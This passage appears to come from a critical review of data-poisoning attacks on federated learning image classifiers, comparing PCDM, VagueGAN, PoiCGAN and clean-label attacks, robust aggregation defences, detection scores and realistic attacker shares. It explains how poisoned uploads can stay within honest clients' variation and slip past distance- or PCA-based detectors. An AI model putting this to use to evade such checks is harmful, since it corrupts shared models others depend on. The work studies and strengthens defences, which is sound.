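| | LASA | 63.96 | 63.23 | 62.79 | 61.15 | 2.81 |

*PCDM* concludes that the attack poses a substantial threat to all the tested defences. This is wrong for MultiKrum, whose accuracy fell by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100. However, MultiKrum lowered accuracy by 6.7 and 13.3 points even without an attack. With 30% malicious clients, it still produced a less accurate model than FedAvg on both datasets, so an operator in these tests would have done better to use no defence.

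Xu and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy. In their experiments without an attack, MultiKrum reached 84.73% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.70% for FedAvg. On CIFAR-100, MultiKrum reached 52.71% and FedAvg 65.98%.

The loss of accuracy probably depends on $m$, the number of uploads that MultiKrum averages. With $m=1$ it is the same as Krum, which discards all uploads but one in each round. *PCDM* doesn't report its value of $m$. Xu and colleagues describe MultiKrum as choosing a single local model, and their CIFAR-100 accuracies without an attack are within 0.1 points of those in *PCDM*, so both groups may have used $m=1$. Bareilles and colleagues' upper bound on MultiKrum's worst-case error is lowest when $m=n-f$, which means averaging 14 uploads if six of 20 are malicious. Averaging 14 would probably lose less accuracy, but it might also let in more of PCDM's uploads.

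It isn't clear why MultiKrum lost so little accuracy. It may have rejected most of the malicious uploads, which would mean they were easier to distinguish from honest ones than the paper claims. Or it may have accepted many of them, and they were about as useful as an honest client's model. Huang and colleagues' pass rate, the share of malicious uploads that a defence accepts, would show which explanation is right, but the PCDM experiments on robust aggregation report only accuracy.

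MultiKrum can be defeated. Xu and colleagues tested an attack called Lie, in which the attacker knows the other clients' updates and shifts each parameter slightly away from their average. With 25% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, Lie lowered FedAvg's accuracy by 4.9 points, about as much as PCDM did with 30%, but it reduced MultiKrum's accuracy to 44.26%. Lie's attacker chooses the upload directly, whereas PCDM's attacker can change only the training data and doesn't know what the other clients upload.

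The claim in *PCDM* is better supported for SignGuard and LASA on CIFAR-10. With 30% malicious clients, their accuracy was only 0.6 and 1.1 points above FedAvg's. LASA did much better on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was almost six points above FedAvg's and the attack lowered it by only 2.8 points. Even a perfect filter would lose some accuracy, because the malicious clients' real images never enter the training. The researchers tested only PCDM against these rules, so the results don't show whether it evades them better than VagueGAN or label flipping.

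They also tested the rules on the 66,113 training images in VRAI, a vehicle dataset. Accuracy fell under every rule as the malicious share rose from 10% to 30%. The paper calls VRAI wireless-specific and treats the result as evidence about real wireless networks, but VRAI's creators introduced it for re-identifying vehicles in aerial photographs. The test adds a new kind of image but provides little evidence about the effects of a wireless connection.

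### Detection by MCD and the composite score

The researchers tested eight detectors against PCDM and six other attacks on Fashion-MNIST. The detectors generally worked well against label flipping, moderately well against added noise, and poorly against generated data. MCD did relatively well against noise and VagueGAN but did not detect PCDM effectively. In two-dimensional plots, PCDM's local models overlap with honest ones and spread about as widely, whereas VagueGAN's cluster tightly.

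This is consistent with the reason for switching to diffusion, but doesn't show that more varied images are the whole explanation. A PCDM client generates its dataset once and reuses it, so its uploads must vary more because the samples differ more from each other. Some of that difference may be noise, which could widen the footprint even if the underlying images were no more varied than VagueGAN's. In the earlier MCD experiments, adding heavy noise to real images gave malicious clients much larger footprints than honest ones. The researchers chose PCDM's settings by measuring the distance between models, which doesn't capture the spread that made VagueGAN detectable.

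To compare detectors, the paper combines two rates into a composite score:

$$100\times\big(0.6\,\mathrm{recall}+0.4\,(1-\mathrm{FPR})\big)$$

Recall is the share of malicious models that the detector catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest models that it wrongly flags. The researchers gave recall more weight because they consider missing an attacker worse than temporarily excluding an honest client. Including false alarms improves on the MCD paper, which counted only detections.

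The score can be misleading, though, because even a useless detector scores well above zero. Flagging nobody scores 40 and flagging everybody scores 60. A detector that flags clients at random averages somewhere in between, so one that scores 55 may be unable to distinguish malicious clients from honest ones at all.

The weights also favour recall more than they appear to. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, missing one of them lowers the score by three points, while wrongly flagging one of the 80 honest clients lowers it by half a point. A missed attacker therefore counts six times as much as a false alarm, although the paper describes the preference as slight.

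The researchers say they plan to work on countermeasures. No later study appears to have repeated their experiments or tested a new defence against PCDM.

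## How the studies measure attack success and concealment

The composite score in *PCDM* is one of many measures of concealment. The studies also differ in how they measure success and in what resources the attackers have. The table compares the six main attacks. "None" in the third column means that the attacker doesn't use the global model to make the samples, although every client still starts training from it.

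| Attack | Attacker's data | Role of the global model | Goal | Malicious share | Success measure | Concealment measure | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonGAN | None needed for the source class | Discriminator | Targeted, or a backdoor | 5–30% in a later re-run | Accuracy on the poisoning task | Detection counts in the re-run | About as visible as label flipping |
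| Grapevine attack | Pooled images from all malicious clients | None | Both | 30% | Accuracy drop, ASR | Inferred from accuracy under defences | No comparison with copied images |
| DFA | None | Guides the images in every round | Untargeted | 20% | Relative loss of accuracy | Pass rate | Biases the model towards one class |
| VagueGAN | Each client's own | None | Untargeted | 5–30% | Accuracy drop | Inverse centroid distance, fluctuation, detection counts | Uploads vary too little |
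| PoiCGAN | Each client's own | None | Targeted | 40% | ASR | Inverse centroid distance, ASR under defences | Relies on a very large malicious share |
| PCDM | Each client's own | None | Untargeted | 5–30% | Accuracy drop | Mean distance between models, composite score | Does little damage under MultiKrum |

Only VagueGAN and PCDM have the same goal, success measure and range of malicious shares, and both come from the same group.

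### Why ASR and accuracy drop cannot be ranked

PoiCGAN's average ASR of 84% can't be compared directly with VagueGAN's reduction of about three points in CIFAR-10 accuracy, because ASR measures a specific misclassification and accuracy counts errors across all classes. In a test set with ten classes of 1,000 images each, a targeted attack might make the model label as "cat" 600 dogs that it used to classify correctly. The ASR would rise by 60 points and overall accuracy would fall by 6. An untargeted attack that caused 60 extra errors in every class would also lower accuracy by 6 points, but those errors could raise the dog-to-cat rate by at most 6 points.

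Both attacks cause 600 errors, and which is worse depends on what people use the model for. A factory might tolerate slightly more errors across all classes but not a model that misses most cracks. The number of classes also matters, because errors in one class out of 100 barely affect overall accuracy. Sun and colleagues seem to have allowed for this, since their results for the two datasets with 100 classes list label flipping as "x10", presumably because they flipped ten classes.

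Accuracy drops are also hard to compare across datasets. With 30% malicious clients and IID data, VagueGAN lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on MNIST and by 19.9 points on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

There is also a problem with how Sun and colleagues define accuracy. Their formula takes each class in turn, counts the correct yes-or-no decisions about whether an image belongs to it, and divides the total by the number of decisions. A misclassified image produces only two wrong decisions, one for its true class and one for the predicted class. With $l$ classes and an ordinary error rate of $e$, the formula gives

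$$a=1-\frac{2e}{l}$$

The printed formula can't give a value below 80% with ten classes, yet the paper reports 76.28% for the clean CIFAR-10 model, so the researchers must have used ordinary accuracy. With the printed formula, VagueGAN's 13.36-point drop on CIFAR-100 would be 0.27 points.

### The confusion rate without an attack

An ASR needs a baseline. For Tolpegin and colleagues' clean model, which already confused 20% of dogs with cats but only 1.6% of aeroplanes with birds, an ASR of 25% would mean a small effect for the first pair and a large one for the second. The simplest correction is to subtract the clean model's confusion rate:

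$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{attack}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{no attack}}$$

The grapevine study reports both a success rate of 58% and a baseline of 2.5%, so its targeted attack clearly worked. Liu and colleagues report no baseline for PoiCGAN. The missing baseline hardly affects how to interpret their highest figures, but it could matter for the lowest ones. Under FLAME, label flipping had an ASR of 8.7%, which is two images if the source class has 23. The clean model misclassified about 17 of the 146 test images, or 2.7 in every 23. The two images may therefore be ordinary mistakes, in which case label flipping had no effect.

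The baseline should come from a run with the same defence and the same split of data between clients, since either can change which classes the model confuses.

### Similarity between clean and poisoned images

Researchers have measured concealment in the training samples, the uploaded models and the behaviour of the global model. An attack can be well hidden in one of these and easy to detect in another.

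The usual measures of a sample's concealment compare the poisoned image with its original, so they suit attacks that alter real images. Yang, Zheng and colleagues used them in *Clean-label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT* for an attack without a GAN. One of ten clients is malicious and tries to make the global model misclassify one particular picture, such as a picture of a cat that it should label "dog". The client slightly alters some of its dog pictures and keeps their correct labels. It chooses the changes so that training on these pictures moves the model in nearly the same direction as training on the cat picture labelled "dog" would.

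If $g_t$ is the gradient for the mislabelled cat and $g_p$ is the total gradient for the altered dogs, the attacker minimises

$$1-\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

which is zero when both point the same way. The attack also adds a term to the training loss that keeps the local model close to the global one, so it isn't pure data poisoning. It starts when the global model has almost converged, to make it less likely that later training will undo the effect.

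Yang and colleagues measured how much the pictures changed in two ways. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) uses the mean squared difference (MSE) between pixel values, which normally run from 0 to 255:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The result is in decibels, and a higher value means the images are more similar. Changing every pixel by 16 levels gives about 24 dB, and making the changes a tenth as large raises it to about 44 dB.

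The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern. For two images $x$ and $y$ with mean brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Software usually calculates it in small windows and averages the results. Identical images score 1. SSIM is useful because PSNR treats all errors of the same size alike, whether they slightly brighten the whole picture or blur its outlines.

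Yang and colleagues report an average PSNR above 60 and an SSIM of about 0.93 in their abstract, but their results table lists a PSNR of 0.7 and an SSIM of 0.6 for the poisoned images. These can't describe the same measurements. A PSNR of 60 means that pixels typically differ by a quarter of one brightness level, while 0.7 means they differ by about 235 levels, almost the difference between black and white. The table also gives the original images a PSNR and an SSIM of 0.9, although an image compared with itself has an infinite PSNR and an SSIM of 1. The study's figures therefore don't establish how similar the images were.

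The attack worked in all ten runs, each with a different target picture. Ten runs is a small sample, since an attack that works 74% of the time would still succeed in all ten about one time in 20. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points from 95%. The study also reports 100% success against Krum and three other robust aggregation rules, but it lists main-task accuracies of 5 and 10 in those tests. Those numbers match the training passes per round in an earlier table, so the columns seem to have shifted, and the defended models' actual accuracy is unclear.

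PSNR and SSIM don't suit GAN attacks, because a generated image has no original to compare it with. Psychogyios and colleagues instead used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares whole sets of images. None of these measures shows whether the server will detect the attack, because the server never receives the images. Similarity matters more when the attacker has only added images to an honest organisation's dataset, where staff might look at them.

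### Distances between uploaded models

Distances between local models are more relevant, because the server can calculate them. But the inverse centroid distance used by Sun and colleagues and Liu and colleagues has no fixed scale. Suppose the honest models centre on $(0,0)$ after projection and the malicious ones on $(3,4)$. The distance between the centroids is 5, so the concealment score is 1/5, or 0.2. Multiplying every parameter by ten keeps the pattern of points the same and makes the malicious clients no easier to pick out, but it increases the distance to 50 and reduces the score to 0.02.

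Ordinary experimental choices can change the scale just as much. Some researchers standardise the parameters before PCA and others don't. Distances also grow with network size. If every parameter differs by 0.001, two models with a million parameters are 1 unit apart before projection, while two with 100 million are 10 units apart.

From plots of the models, Sun and colleagues judged that VagueGAN becomes detectable when the score falls below 0.05, meaning the centroids are more than 20 units apart. In a single experiment, PoiCGAN scored 375, a distance of 0.0027, and label flipping scored 67, a distance of 0.015. Label flipping's score is more than 1,000 times the VagueGAN limit, so by that limit it would also be undetectable, yet Liu and colleagues use it as an example of a poorly hidden attack.

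*PCDM* uses a limit of about 15 for a different quantity, the average distance between a malicious client's projected models and those of all the clients. Lower is better here because the researchers don't invert the distance. The average also includes the normal differences between clients, so an honest client could exceed 15 if the honest models were far enough apart. The limits of 0.05 and 15 and the score of 375 aren't comparable.

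Centroids also don't reflect differences in spread. If four honest models are at $(5,0)$, $(-5,0)$, $(0,5)$ and $(0,-5)$, and four malicious ones are at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, both groups centre on $(0,0)$, so the centroid distance is zero and its inverse is infinite. But the honest models have footprints of 5 and the malicious ones have footprints of 1, so a detector that measured footprints would find every malicious client. MCD detected VagueGAN in much the same way.

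The projection can also hide an attack. PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones that separate malicious models from honest ones. In a hypothetical example, models have three coordinates, and honest clients vary along them with standard deviations of 10, 5 and 1. A fifth of the clients are malicious and differ only by 4 units in the third coordinate. A two-dimensional plot would leave out that coordinate and show the groups completely mixed, but a detector that used the third coordinate could catch about 98% of the malicious uploads while wrongly flagging about 2% of the honest ones.

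Even two groups of honest clients have a centroid distance above zero. With eight clients in one group, two in the other and a standard deviation of 5 in each direction, the typical distance is about 5.6. The distance of 5 in the first example would then be no larger than expected by chance. A more useful measure would divide the centroid distance by the honest clients' spread, as MCD does in one part of its score, and compare the result with the values for random groups of honest clients.

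### The global model's accuracy over time

An operator can monitor the global model's accuracy but usually can't compare it with an attack-free run. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that should reach 85% accuracy but reaches only 78 to 82% because of poisoning. The operator may assume that this is the best possible result, so a steady loss of a few points can go unnoticed for a long time.

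Sudden changes are easier to notice, so Sun and colleagues also consider how much accuracy fluctuates. They found that accuracy tends to fall after a round with more than two malicious clients, then recovers. With 12 malicious clients among 60 and ten drawn per round, nearly a third of rounds have more than two. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fluctuated less under VagueGAN than under the other attacks. VagueGAN still lowered accuracy slightly more than label flipping did, so the smaller fluctuations weren't just the result of a weaker attack.

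Sun and colleagues conclude that the other attacks are easy to detect from these fluctuations alone. But they only plot the fluctuations as curves and give no numerical measure or alarm threshold. Accuracy also fluctuates without an attack, particularly when clients hold different kinds of data, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch label flipping might also go off during honest training.

### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

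A better measure of concealment is the share of malicious clients that a detector catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. Most detectors give each client a score and flag those above a threshold. For example, a system might have 80 honest and 20 malicious clients. With a low threshold, the detector catches 18 malicious clients but also flags 24 honest ones. With a higher threshold, it flags only four honest clients but catches six malicious ones. Two researchers could therefore report detection rates of 90% and 30% for the same attack and detector because they chose different thresholds.

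If both researchers allowed 5% false alarms, they would get the same answer. They would also have a baseline for comparison, since flagging clients at random would catch 5% of the malicious ones. This measure doesn't depend on the scale of the parameters if the detector doesn't.

False alarms are especially important to measure because honest clients start each round from the poisoned global model, so poisoning affects their models too. Sun and colleagues found that VagueGAN made some honest models look like outliers, and that poisoned models could look more normal than honest ones.

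Detection rates don't measure how much damage an attack does. With 30% of clients flipping labels, the UMAP detector found only 3.3 of the six malicious clients on average, but Sun and colleagues report that accuracy still recovered 1.86 of the roughly 2.5 points lost. Missing even one client could be disastrous in other attacks, for example if that client scaled up its update enough to overwrite the global model.

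Researchers should measure an attack's damage by comparing results under the same defence with and without the attack. Otherwise they might attribute a loss of 7.46 points on CIFAR-10 under MultiKrum to PCDM, when the attack accounts for only 0.72 points.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

*PCDM* describes the trade-off between damage and concealment as inherent, and Sun and colleagues consider high levels of both practically infeasible. The basic argument is sound. As with a perfect generator, uploads statistically identical to honest ones would escape detection but do no harm, so an attacker has to make them differ.

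This doesn't establish how large the difference has to be. Let $\tau$ be the total variation distance between honest and malicious uploads, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For a detector that looks at one upload,

$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}\le\tau$$

If $\tau$ is 0.01, a detector with 5% false alarms catches at most 6% of malicious uploads. One such upload can change the probability of any training outcome by at most one percentage point. But in a simulation with about 400 malicious uploads, these effects can add up, and the argument no longer limits the total damage. The server can also combine evidence from many uploads, as MCD does, so the outcome depends partly on whether the attacker or the server makes better use of repeated uploads.

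The more honest clients differ from each other, the more an attacker can change its upload without standing out. Suppose a malicious client shifts every parameter by half the standard deviation among honest clients. Its upload is then half as far from the honest average as a typical honest upload, so a detector that measures distance is less likely to flag it. Malicious clients can also all push in the same direction, while honest deviations largely cancel out when the server averages them. With 30% of clients malicious, PCDM lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.6 points with IID data and by 7.3 points with non-IID data.

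A targeted change can also be very small. Suppose a linear classifier scores the correct class $m$ higher than the target class for an image with features $h$. Changing the difference between the two classes' weights by a vector of length $m/\|h\|$ can erase that lead. If honest clients vary by more than this in the same direction, the change won't stand out. Misclassifying one chosen picture, as Yang and colleagues attempted, may seriously harm one person while barely changing accuracy on a test set.

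The evidence in the papers fits the weaker claim that turning up one setting of a given attack, such as VagueGAN's suppression factor, increases damage and reduces concealment. But a different attack can be better at both. *PCDM* reports that adding its poisoning vector improved both damage and concealment over the same model without it. If that is right, the trade-off applies to the choice of settings within an attack and is not a fixed limit on all attacks.

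Label flipping can also be tuned. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the amount of mislabelled data. More of it produced larger updates, which would do more harm if the server accepted them, but robust aggregation was also more likely to filter them out. The researchers therefore chose the amount that moved the result furthest after the defence was applied. Sun and colleagues and Liu and colleagues compared their GANs with label flipping that they hadn't tuned to each defence. Comparing the GANs with tuned label flipping would be a fairer test of whether a GAN offers a better trade-off.

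### Malicious shares in production systems

In the cases in the table, 5 to 40% of clients were malicious. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that in large production systems at most 0.1% was plausible for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Earlier work on untargeted attacks had mostly assumed 20 to 50%. Their example is Google's phone keyboard, which had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them and a million to control even 0.1%.

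An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each or take over other people's, but would then have to avoid anti-abuse systems and keep up with changes to the app. Someone able to do this could make money more directly, for instance through bank fraud. An insider at the company might control far more clients, but could probably control the server as well, and the attacks considered here don't cover that case.

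Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks at these lower shares with plain averaging. One of their datasets, Purchase, contains shopping records. The figures are test accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

They concluded that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That fits the data poisoning results, but model poisoning caused substantial losses of 9 and 10 points. Their conclusion is better supported when the server used robust aggregation. In most of those settings, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than 1%, even with 1% malicious clients. Capping the length of each update worked about as well as more complex rules.

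The data poisoning tests also allowed malicious clients to hold up to 100 times the average amount of data. If 0.1% of clients were malicious, they could therefore supply about 9% of all training samples, which is closer to the GAN experiments than the 0.1% figure is. Limiting how much data each client could contribute was a very effective defence.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also question the access that PoisonGAN and DFA require. They argue that someone who only corrupts the data on a phone can't see the model being trained. Someone who can see it has broken into the device and could alter the update directly, which is more powerful. On this view, an attacker has little reason to use the global model to make false data. VagueGAN, PoiCGAN and PCDM fit the argument better because their generators don't need the global model. The objection is weaker where participants run their own client software,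 as in an open research project, because they receive the model without breaking into anything.

A low share of malicious clients would also change how well detection works. If 0.1% of a large population is malicious and the server samples 50 clients per round, only about one round in 20 includes a malicious client. Among 10,000 clients there would be ten attackers, and a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 500 honest clients. Even if it caught all ten attackers, 98% of the flagged clients would be honest.

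In a small federation of 20 hospitals or factories, one malicious participant is already 5% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective in systems of up to 100 organisations, even with plain averaging. They also considered model poisoning unlikely there because such organisations have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software. However, in the simulation by Sun and colleagues with 5% malicious clients and IID data, VagueGAN lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100.

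Researchers still disagree about what share of malicious clients to test. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) repeats the criticism that many attacks need 20 to 50% malicious clients to remain effective, which misrepresents the practical risk. It adds that computing an attack can delay malicious clients' uploads. This matters more for DFA, which makes new images in every round, than for VagueGAN or PCDM. *XFED*, a model poisoning study from the same year, simulated a more realistic population of 10,000 clients and sampled 1% of them per round. But its malicious shares ranged from 1 to 30%, so even the lowest was 100 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues considered plausible for model poisoning.

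The lowest share in the main VagueGAN and PCDM experiments was 5%, which is 50 times the proposed 0.1% limit for data poisoning. If VagueGAN's damage on CIFAR-10 shrank in proportion, a 0.1% share would lower accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points, or three images in a test set of 10,000. The damage may not shrink in proportion, but an effect that small would be hard to distinguish from normal variation between training runs.
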